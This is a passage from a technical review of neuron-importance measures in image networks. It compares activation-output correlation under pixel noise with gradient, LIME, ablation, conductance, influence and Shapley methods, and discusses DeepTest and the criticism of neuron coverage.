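Independent pixel noise avoids the single-parameter problem, but it changes the picture in ways that photographs seldom vary. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that repeat a few times across its width to fine ones that alternate at nearly every pixel. The number of repeats across the width is the pattern's spatial frequency.

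In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation pictures in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) and found them concentrated at low frequencies. They also found that fog and contrast changes act mostly on low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports that in natural scenes, power (the squared strength of a pattern) typically falls as frequency to the power 2.4. A pattern ten times finer therefore has about 250 times less power. White noise has the same power at every frequency, as *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) notes. Multiplicative noise also has a flat spectrum on average if each pixel gets its own random number.

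The formula shows that pixel noise can rank neurons that respond to fine detail much higher than natural variation would. Suppose the output depends equally on a coarse pattern and on one ten times finer, while neuron C responds only to the coarse pattern and neuron D only to the fine one. With pixel noise, both score 0.71. If the copies varied as photographs do, with 250 times more power in the coarse pattern, C would score 1.00 and D 0.06.

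Such a ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because networks do use fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving detail nearly invisible to people, and classifiers trained on these pictures still exceeded 50% accuracy. They also found that ordinary networks are highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, and that training on noisy pictures makes them much less sensitive at high frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. So the size of this effect on a ranking probably varies between networks, and we can't predict it from the noise spectrum alone.

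### The link between perturbation methods and gradients

The derivation expresses a procedure that uses no gradients as a comparison of gradients. Researchers have proved similar results for methods that score pixels and image regions.

SmoothGrad is a method that adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times, computes the output's gradient on each copy and averages the gradients. C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, makes the same noisy copies but fits a linear model to the outputs and reports its coefficients. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that the two methods give the same answer when the number of copies is large:

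explanation = S⁻¹ × covariance of each pixel with the output

Their proof uses Stein's lemma. If the noise is Gaussian and the network meets mild conditions, the covariance between the pixels and the output equals *S* times the average gradient over the noisy copies, at any noise strength. This makes part of the neuron formula exact for first-layer neurons. Before ReLU, such a neuron's mean activation is a weighted sum of pixels with fixed weights *a*, so its covariance with the output is exactly a′S times the average gradient. The variance of the output is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't affect their order. The formula remains an approximation for deeper neurons, whose activations aren't weighted sums of pixels.

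The result of Agarwal and colleagues includes the factor S⁻¹, which divides out the effect of the noise. The activation-output correlation lacks this factor. In the two-pixel example, C-LIME returns (1, 2) with both additive and multiplicative noise. Agarwal and colleagues prove that on any linear function both methods return the function's weights, up to a multiple. The correlation fails this basic check, since it ranked A and B differently on a linear network when only the noise changed.

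Dividing by *S* requires *S* to have an inverse, so the theorem excludes single-parameter perturbations. If all pixels change together, regression can't separate their effects on the output. Multiplicative noise has the same problem on a picture with black pixels, because those pixels stay black and their effect can't be measured. Integrated gradients also uses pictures along a single line, but it can separate the pixels' effects because it computes the derivative for each pixel directly.

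Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks with ten nodes per hidden layer, trained on one simulated dataset and on tables of company finances and shopping sessions with at most 15 inputs. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 noisy copies. A photograph has far more inputs, and 50 copies cannot determine 150,528 coefficients. Correlating one neuron with the output is much less demanding because it estimates only one number.

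### What LIME does with black regions

LIME for images covers patches of the image, and the choice of perturbation still affects the result. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. For a linear model, a patch's coefficient converges to a sum over the patch's pixels, where each term is the model's weight for that pixel times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement.

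If each pixel of the two-pixel picture is its own patch and the replacement is black, the coefficients are 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the replacement is mid-grey, they are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Apart from the minus sign, these are the numbers multiplicative noise produced before and after the mean subtraction. In both methods, a pixel counts only to the extent that the perturbation can change its value.

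Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this on a handwritten digit. They built a linear model with its largest weights in the lower right corner, where the picture was black, and ran LIME with black as the replacement. LIME gave the patch in that corner a coefficient of zero, so someone reading the explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't depend on that corner.

They also tested how well a linear approximation reproduces LIME's results on real networks. For each network, they built a linear function from gradients averaged along the line between the picture and its replacement, then compared the function's top five patches with LIME's. The Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Lengerich and colleagues used, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3,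 compared with about 0.05 for random patches. These results suggest that linear reasoning is less reliable for deep networks, although the test compared patches instead of neurons and used large perturbations, since LIME switches off each patch with probability one half.

### Is there a best choice of noise?

Eight common explanation methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, fit a linear model to the network around one input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that these methods differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and in how they measure the error of the fit. For example, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient as its additive Gaussian noise shrinks. If the perturbation instead multiplies the whole picture by a single number close to 1, the paper's framework gives the gradient times the pixel values.

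They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits a curved network in one neighbourhood, it fits badly in another, so there is no point in looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't apply when the network is linear, because one explanation then fits everywhere. But the activation-output correlation depends on the perturbation even when the network is linear, as the two-pixel example shows. Anyone reporting a ranking based on this correlation should therefore report the perturbation as part of the result.

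The strength of the noise also matters when a network's response is nonlinear. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025), a later study of SmoothGrad, shows that stronger noise averages away responses that fluctuate rapidly as a pixel's value changes. In the version that squares the gradients, changing the noise scale can even produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The paper proposes a way to choose a standard scale, which reduces the inconsistency but doesn't make one scale correct for every purpose.

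### Where the small-perturbation formula fails

The formula assumes that the neuron and the output respond linearly to changes in the image. A ReLU network does so only while none of its units switches on or off. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far the image can change before a unit switches. A unit's distance to its switching point is the absolute value of its input to the ReLU divided by the length of that input's gradient with respect to the image. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius within which the network is guaranteed to be linear.

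A unit with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of length 2 is 0.25 away from its switching point. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel moves the picture by about 0.05 along the unit's gradient, so this unit will almost never switch. But VGG-16 applies ReLU to more than 13 million values for a single picture, and some of them are bound to be close enough to zero to switch under any realistic noise. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that, before training, the average distance to the nearest switch is inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

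That may not matter much, since one switch among millions makes the response only slightly less linear. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) compared networks using leaky ReLU, which reduces negative values instead of removing them, with linear approximations of the same networks. On 100,000 noisy inputs, the output distributions were close, and the error grew in proportion to the size of the noise. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far the training loss departed from linearity on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The departures were about a hundred times smaller for robustly trained models than for an ordinary one, so the formula is likely to remain accurate at higher noise levels for robust models.

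The formula is less accurate for neurons close to their switching point. Suppose a neuron holds a single number which, before ReLU, is perfectly correlated with the output but averages one standard deviation below zero. The neuron is off for the original picture, so its gradient after ReLU is zero and the formula gives no correlation. If its values across the perturbed copies follow a bell curve, however, it switches on in about 16% of them, and its correlation with the output after ReLU is 0.61. Before ReLU, the correlation is 1. The 2017 paper is ambiguous about where to read the activation, and this choice can change a score considerably. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) derives the covariance after ReLU without approximating ReLU as a straight line.

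Max pooling causes a similar break. If two positions are almost tied for the largest value, a little noise can change which one is larger, and the gradient jumps to a different part of the picture. For two exactly tied positions with independent noise of equal size, the pooled value has a correlation of 0.61 with each. The gradient would give a correlation of 1 for whichever position is currently larger and 0 for the other. Using the maximum of a neuron's grid as its activation has the same effect, while using the mean avoids it.

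### Scores or probabilities

A classifier's logits (its final scores before softmax) and its probabilities after softmax can give different rankings. Lengerich and colleagues define the output only as the network's "overall output", which could mean either.

One reason is saturation. In a classifier with two classes, suppose the logit of "person" exceeds the other logit by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on five copies. The probabilities of "person" are then 1.000, 1.000, 0.998, 0.982 and 0.881. A neuron whose activation equals the difference in logits has a correlation of 1 with that difference but only 0.79 with the probability. The last copy accounts for 78% of the variance in the probability. If most copies have probabilities near 1, a ranking based on probabilities may therefore depend mainly on the few copies with lower ones.

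The other reason is that a logit can rise without making its class more probable. The probability of a class depends on its logit relative to the others. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the output with gradient (1, 2) is the logit for "dog", and the only other class is "cat", whose logit has gradient (1, 0). The first pixel raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the dog probability. The gradient of that probability is proportional to the difference between the two logit gradients, (0, 2). With weak multiplicative noise on the raw pixels, neuron A has a correlation of 0.98 with the dog logit and 0 with the dog probability, while neuron B's correlations are 0.20 and 1.00. Measuring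 against the probability instead of the logit therefore reverses the neurons' ranking, as changing the noise did.

This can happen in a full-sized network too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier so that units in one corner of its last pooling layer added the same amount to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, and so did the heatmaps that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, made from them, but its heatmaps made from the logits became strongly distorted. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) later explained this for Grad-CAM in general by deriving that a probability heatmap is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. Anything the logit heatmaps share therefore cancels.

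Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in most cases, but allow that logits may work better for methods whose gradients vanish when the network is confident. A correlation is less affected, because shrinking the output's whole gradient doesn't change an angle, but the bending in the five-copy example remains. The logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), avoids both difficulties because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, and it doesn't flatten out as the probability approaches 1. In the five-copy example, it equals the difference in logits, and the neuron's correlation returns to 1.

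## Does a neuron that correlates with the output influence it?

A neuron that correlates with the output doesn't necessarily influence it, however carefully the researcher chooses the noise and the output. Perturbing the image changes both the neuron's activation and the output, so the two can move together even if the output doesn't depend on the neuron. Statisticians call the perturbation a common cause of both changes.

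For example, blurring a photograph of a dog weakens both a channel that responds to fur and one that responds to the outline of the ears. If the classifier uses only the ear channel, the "dog" score falls as the blur increases. The fur channel's activation falls too, so it correlates strongly with the score without influencing it. More copies don't fix this, because they only reduce the random error in the estimated correlation, and the true correlation is high.

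### Three neurons with known effects

Suppose the output is 2×h1 + h2 + 0×h3, where h1, h2 and h3 are the activations of three neurons. Neurons h2 and h3 have the same incoming weights, so h3 always copies h2. On three altered copies of a picture, the values are:

| Copy | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Both h2 and h3 correlate perfectly with the output, while h1 gets no score because it never varies. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 10 on every copy. Setting h2 to zero lowers it by 1, 2 and 3, or 2 on average, and setting h3 to zero changes nothing. Correlation therefore gives h3 a perfect score although it has no influence, and can't score h1, which has the most. Activation precision would rank h1 first because it is steady, but it would do the same if h1's weight were 0 and h1 had no influence on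 the output.

A different perturbation might make h1 vary, and the correlation could then detect it. But h2 and h3 respond identically to every picture, so no perturbation of the picture can separate them.

### What the recorded values leave open

A second network could feed the same neurons into a different formula, 10 + h3, and produce exactly the same table. In that network, ablating h1 would not change the output, and ablating h3 would change it by 2 on average. Any score computed from the table alone must be the same for both networks, so no such score can give the right ablation effects for both.

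*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the recorded activations never varied. If the class of possible networks is broad enough, the recorded data are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Activations from fifty copies can vary in at most 49 independent directions, while a layer of 256 channels has 256 even when each channel is reduced to one number. Ablating a single channel will therefore almost always move the layer's activations in a direction in which they didn't vary across the copies.

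The proof still allows a researcher with access to the network to measure influence, by computing gradients or by changing an activation and observing the output. Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps in language models, using features (combinations of neurons) instead of single neurons. They ablated one feature at a time. In the cases where the output changed, gradients predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The regression may have scored below 50% because it reads only the last position in the text, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

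### Ablation

For a neuron with activation *h* and a replacement value *c*,

ablation effect = F(x) − F(x, with h set to c)

where F(x) is the output for picture *x*. The researcher has to choose *c*, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two usual options, zero and the neuron's average over the training data.

The choice of *c* can change the measured effect. In the three-neuron example, *c* = 0 gives effects of 10, 2 and 0. If *c* is instead each neuron's average over the three copies, h1 stays at 5 and ablating it has no effect. If *c* is h1's average over ordinary photographs, and that average is 3, the effect is 4. So averaging over the perturbed copies can hide the same steady neurons that the correlation misses.

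Researchers disagree about whether to replace a neuron's output with its average or with zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use the average over a set of validation pictures, because it preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, expected trouble from values that a neuron seldom takes, since these could damage the network for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role. But when they compared the two options on networks for CIFAR-10, averages did more damage than zeros, so they used zeros.

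Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, and both are 2. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 2, but removing both lowers it to 0. *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2021) found that such interactions matter even in a small network that plays an arcade game. Removing its elements one at a time gave biased results, and removing several together revealed details that single removals had missed.

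### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a measure called conductance, which follows the picture as it changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, into the actual photograph. At each step, it multiplies the change in the neuron by the output's sensitivity to that neuron, and then it adds up the products. For a neuron with activation *y*,

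conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where *i* runs over the pixels, x′ is the baseline, and both derivatives apply to the intermediate picture x′ + α(x − x′).

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline. If all three neurons in the example are at 0 on the baseline and respond linearly between the baseline and the second copy, their conductances on that copy are 10, 2 and 0, which add up to the whole output of 12.

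Conductance also works when the output saturates. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, and the output equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at the actual picture, where the activation is 2, is zero, which suggests that the neuron doesn't matter. Its conductance is 1, because the output rose from 0 to 1 as the activation rose.

The researcher has to choose the baseline. If h1 is already at 5 on a black image, its conductance is 0 in the linear example, however large its weight is. A black baseline also assigns zero attribution to the black pixels in a photograph, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. LIME missed the dark corner of the handwritten digit for the same reason.

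### Influence averaged over a set of inputs

In 2018, Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed distributional influence, which averages the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron:

influence = ∫ (∂g/∂z) P(x) dx

Here *z* is the neuron's activation, *g* is the part of the network after the neuron's layer, and P is the weight given to each input. The researcher chooses the layer, the output quantity and P. If P puts all the weight on a single photograph, the measure is the ordinary gradient. P can also cover all pictures of a class, or the 50 noisy copies a researcher has already made to compute a correlation.

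The output quantity can be a comparison, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". When Leino and colleagues used this comparison on VGG16, the most influential channel in one layer mostly picked out the car's hard top.

In the three-neuron example, the influences are 2, 1 and 0 whatever the activations are, because influence is the change in output per unit of activation. Influence has the same scale problem as precision. If a neuron's activations are divided by 10 and its outgoing weights are multiplied by 10 to compensate, its influence becomes ten times larger. This rescaling doesn't change the results of ablation to zero or conductance.

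### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Ghorbani and Zou treat neurons as the players and a measure of the network's performance as the winnings. A neuron's value is its average contribution over all combinations of other working neurons:

φᵢ = (1 ÷ N) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] ÷ C(N − 1, |S|)

N is the number of neurons, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain neuron *i*. V(S) is the performance when only the neurons in S work normally, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

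Shapley values assign credit to both of the neurons that can substitute for each other. Whichever neuron is added first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each neuron is added first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 1.

Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly because the number of combinations doubles with every added neuron. Inception-v3, the classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final scores. They estimate the values by removing neurons in random orders and recording how much the network's performance drops after each removal. They save time by sampling mainly the neurons whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses these approximations because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

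The researcher has to choose the performance measure and the value that replaces a removed neuron's output. If the measure is accuracy over thousands of pictures, the result describes the network's general behaviour and may not explain a decision about one photograph.

The table applies each measure to the three-neuron example, averaged over the copies where the score varies between them.

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 | The researcher chooses |
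|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-output correlation | none | 1 | 1 | Perturbation |
| Ablation to zero | 10 | 2 | 0 | Replacement value |
| Ablation to the average over the copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | Replacement value |
| Conductance, all neurons at zero on the baseline | 10 | 2 | 0 | Baseline image |
| Distributional influence | 2 | 1 | 0 | Layer, output quantity, set of inputs |
| Shapley value, removed neurons at zero | 10 | 2 | 0 | Performance measure, replacement value |

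### What happened when researchers deleted neurons

Morcos and colleagues asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ its average over all the other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's loss (its error score) on test pictures changed.

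The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 on a network for handwritten digits. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative relation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, deleting selective channels was no more harmful than deleting unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that is also high for neurons that distinguish several classes.

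These results are strong evidence that a neuron can be closely associated with a class without being necessary for recognising it. They don't show that the network doesn't use selective neurons, because Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time for this comparison, and other neurons may compensate for the loss of a selective one. Selectivity is also measured across different photographs, so we can't infer from these results how poorly the correlation between activation and output would predict a neuron's influence on perturbed copies of a single photograph.

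Strong activation is a poor guide to a neuron's influence too. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters in GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet pictures and compared the drop in the class score with several measures. For each picture, they tested the ten filters ranked highest by each measure. The correlation with the drop was 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation. The product of gradient and activation had the highest correlation, 0.92, but the researchers point out that the test favours this measure because ablating one filter is much like computing a gradient. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average.

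Leino and colleagues ran the opposite test and kept only the chosen neurons. They tried to recognise one class at a time using a small part of a 4,096-neuron layer in VGG16. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14% of the pictures, the best group chosen by influence recognised 71%, and the best group chosen by average activation recognised 21%. Groups chosen by influence also did better on the other four classes. With about 1% of the neurons, they could match the full network, while groups chosen by activation recognised no pictures of the class.

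Ghorbani and Zou cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38% by removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values, and to 8% by removing 20. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When they chose filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to match the damage from removing the 30 with the highest Shapley values. This comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because they are calculated by removing filters and measuring accuracy.

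A neuron may also influence how the network classifies a picture that activates it only moderately. In the ResNet-50 experiment from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng (2024), the 100 pictures that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect. The top 10% of pictures accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. If every picture mattered equally, these figures would be 0.2%, 10% and 50%. Strongly activating pictures therefore contributed more than their share, but most of the effect came from pictures outside the top 10%.

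### Comparisons in recent vision models

The closest test of neurons that respond to noise uses radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar scene. Adding speckle, a grainy multiplicative noise, made the reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna then reset 64 of the 3,072 neurons in one layer of the noisy run to their values from the clean image, a form of activation patching, and measured how much of the lost quality returned.

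They ranked the neurons on one set of scenes and tested the choice on 72 new ones:

| How they chose the 64 neurons | Lost quality recovered |
|---|---|
| Gradient estimate of each neuron's effect | 44.7% |
| Size of the neuron's change under noise | 29.1% |
| Activation | 13.4% |
| At random, three sets | 0.2% to 5.1% |

Choosing the neurons that changed most under noise worked much better than chance, but clearly worse than choosing them by their estimated effects. It did badly in a second network, trained on ordinary photographs, where it recovered −1.1% and 4.4% under two ways of scaling the input, while the gradient estimate recovered 18.0% and 12.1%. Singh and Krishna also identified 36 neurons in the radar network that responded specifically to speckle, and resetting them made the reconstruction slightly worse.

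The 64 neurons with the largest estimated effects also affected the output on clean images. Replacing their activations with averages lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042, while doing the same to six comparison groups lowered it by at most 0.002. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because resetting the 64 neurons brought no clear improvement when the same network classified land cover.

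In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used integrated gradients to compute how much each channel contributed to the top class score for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They then used a small network to group channels that contributed together, and separately to group channels by their activations. For each class, they took the group most correlated with the class and deleted the most heavily weighted channels in that group. The network stopped recognising the class after fewer deletions when the groups were based on contributions. Deletions guided by contributions also worked better in a vision transformer.

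Both sets of groups relied on correlation with the class, so the difference between them came from whether the researchers correlated contributions or activations. Using contributions instead of activations might also improve a ranking on a perturbed set. In the three-neuron example, h3's contribution is 0 on every copy, so it would no longer get a perfect score. But h1's contribution is 10 on every copy, so the correlation would still miss it.

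*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence against ranking neurons by activation. In models that answer questions about colour and counting in pictures, ablating the neurons with the most connections in a graph of the network hurt accuracy more than ablating the most active ones. None of these comparisons tested the correlation between activation and output on copies of one photograph, so its exact error rate is unknown.

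### When correlation is still useful

Correlating neurons with the output takes much less compute than ablating them. With 50 copies, 50 runs of the network are enough to score every neuron, while ablating each of the 2,048 channels in layers 3 to 9 of VGG-16 on every copy would take 102,400 runs. This advantage mostly disappears if the researcher can compute gradients, because one backward pass per copy gives the gradient for every neuron. Correlation is more useful when the researcher can record activations but can't change them or compute gradients.

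Correlation also suits the narrower question of why the output rose from 11 to 13 across the three copies. Neuron h1 contributes 10 points to the output on every copy, so it explains none of the rise. Correlation correctly leaves h1 out and includes h2. It also includes h3 by mistake, and only an intervention or a gradient would reveal that.

Rankings based on association sometimes agree with ablation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) studied a network that estimates the effect of a treatment, and ranked its neurons by how much they helped a linear model predict a background variable. Ablating the top-ranked neurons changed the estimate most. The network didn't process images, but the result shows that a ranking by association can be a reasonable place to start.

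A researcher could therefore use correlation as a filter, then ablate each of the 100 highest-scoring channels on the original photograph. This takes about 150 runs in total and would rule out neurons like h3, but it would miss neurons like h1, which the filter discards. Adding the channels with the highest average activations to the shortlist would catch h1 in this example, but not a steady neuron with a small activation and a large outgoing weight.

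## Do different kinds of perturbation activate different neurons?

The correlation formula predicts that a ranking of neurons will depend on the type of perturbation. The most direct evidence, from tests of self-driving software, suggests that blurring a photograph and rotating it also often activate different neurons, although some of the difference probably comes from the strength of each perturbation rather than its type.

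### Seven ways to alter a driving scene

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment while developing *DeepTest*, a tool for finding mistakes in networks that steer cars. These networks take images from a car's camera and output a steering angle. The researchers tested three entries from a public competition. Rambo, which placed second, combines three convolutional networks. Chauffeur, which placed third, feeds the output of a convolutional network into a recurrent one, which carries over information from earlier frames. Epoch, which placed sixth, is a single convolutional network.

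They picked 1,000 pictures at random and altered each one with seven transformations: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear (slanting the picture sideways) and translation (shifting it). Ten settings for each transformation gave 70,000 altered pictures. For every picture, they recorded which neurons were active, counting a neuron as active if its value, scaled relative to its layer, was above 0.2. For a convolutional neuron, they used the mean of its grid of values.

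They then compared the sets of neurons that two transformations of the same picture activated, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. If blur activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rotation activates neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share 2 of 6 neurons, so the index is 2/6 and the distance is 0.67. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no neurons in common.

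The paper lists seven median distances for six networks: 0.53, 0.002, 0.67, 0.12, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.65. If they follow the order of the names, Chauffeur's convolutional network has 0.53, its recurrent network 0.002 and Epoch 0.67. That leaves four values for Rambo's three networks, and it isn't clear which one is extra. When two transformations activate equally many neurons, a distance of 0.67 means they share half of those neurons, and 0.12 means about 94%. So the effect ranges from large to quite small, even among convolutional networks.

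Tian and colleagues attribute the recurrent network's tiny distance to its memory of earlier inputs. The network takes in features from 100 consecutive frames, so if they altered only one frame, 99% of its input stayed the same.

### Which transformations activate the most extra neurons?

Tian and colleagues also measured how many more neurons each transformation activated than the original picture did. These are the median increases for three of the networks:

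| Transformation | Epoch | Chauffeur (convolutional) | Rambo (third network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 21% | 28% | 31% |
| Scaling | 93% | 0.67% | 4% |
| Translation | 155% | 99% | 263% |
| Contrast | 179% | 80% | 18% |
| Rotation | 193% | 134% | 89% |
| Brightness | 269% | 67% | 66% |
| Shear | 398% | 113% | 167% |

Shear activates the most additional neurons in Epoch, rotation in Chauffeur and translation in Rambo. Scaling nearly doubles the number of active neurons in Epoch but has almost no effect in Chauffeur. A researcher therefore can't tell from one network which perturbations will activate the most neurons in another.

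The percentages also start from a low base. Shear added 167 neurons in Epoch, a 398% increase, so a typical original picture activated only about 42 of the network's 2,500 neurons. With shear, the total was still only about 8%. Even when Tian and colleagues pooled 7,000 altered copies of 100 pictures, 59% of Epoch's neurons never passed the threshold. Methods that discard inactive neurons before ranking the rest, as activation precision does, could therefore rank quite different sets of neurons depending on the perturbation.

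### Type or strength?

The experiment varied the strength of the perturbations along with their type. Most of the blur settings mixed each pixel with neighbours in a window no more than seven pixels wide. The strongest shear slanted vertical lines to 45 degrees, and the strongest scaling enlarged the picture sixfold. Contrast went up to a gain of 3, which turns every pixel value of 85 or more into 255, the maximum. Blur may have added the fewest neurons in Epoch because it changed the pictures least. Isolating the effect of type would require matching the strengths, which the tool didn't need for its purpose of finding steering mistakes.

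The paper also lacks a baseline. It compares different transformations, such as blur and rotation, but gives no distance between two settings of the same transformation. Rotating a picture by 3 degrees and by 30 degrees might also activate very different neurons. A distance of 0.67 between transformations would show that type matters a great deal if the typical distance between two rotations in Epoch were 0.10, but would show little about type if it were 0.60. The researchers already had the altered pictures needed to calculate these distances.

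Some of the extra neurons may be responding to an edge that the perturbation adds to the picture. Rotation, shear and translation leave part of the frame empty, and OpenCV, the image library Tian and colleagues used, fills such gaps with black by default. Black fill creates a strong edge where it meets the scene. An added edge would fit the results for Chauffeur and Rambo, where enlarging the picture, which leaves no gap, added almost no neurons. But enlarging also pushes most of the scene out of view, which could explain the same result.

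### What counts as an active neuron

A fixed threshold can make tiny changes look large. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and three neurons have scaled values of 0.90, 0.21 and 0.19 on one copy and 0.90, 0.19 and 0.21 on another. Neurons 1 and 2 are active on the first copy, and neurons 1 and 3 on the second, so the Jaccard distance is 0.67, although no value changed by more than 0.02. A fixed threshold can also hide large changes. A neuron that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 counts as unchanged because both values are above the threshold.

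A neuron can also cross the threshold because of a change elsewhere in its layer. The usual scaling sets the lowest value in the layer to 0 and the highest to 1. If the values run from 0 to 4, a neuron with a value of 1 has a scaled value of 0.25 and is active. If a perturbation raises the highest value to 6, the neuron's scaled value drops to 0.17 and it becomes inactive, even though its unscaled value is still 1.

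The share of neurons counted as activated depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across eight networks, the original test pictures activated an average of 86% of the neurons with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. The Jaccard distances in DeepTest would probably also change with the threshold, perhaps considerably.

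An activation-output correlation has no such threshold and uses the whole range of a neuron's values. Two perturbations could therefore activate different sets of neurons and still produce similar rankings, or activate the same set and rank it differently. Tian and colleagues didn't rank neurons, so they didn't test whether rankings depend on the type of perturbation, though their result makes it plausible.

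### The criticism of neuron coverage

The threshold count comes from *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test picture activates. It resembles code coverage in software testing, the share of a program that the tests run. In three networks for handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test pictures activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons. DeepTest searches for combinations of transformations that raise neuron coverage, on the assumption that activating more neurons tests more of the network's behaviour.

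Later studies cast serious doubt on that assumption. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of pictures with methods that alter a picture to fool a network. They modified these methods to also favor changes that activate more neurons. They then compared each set's coverage with its success at fooling the network, across different networks, methods and thresholds. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural.

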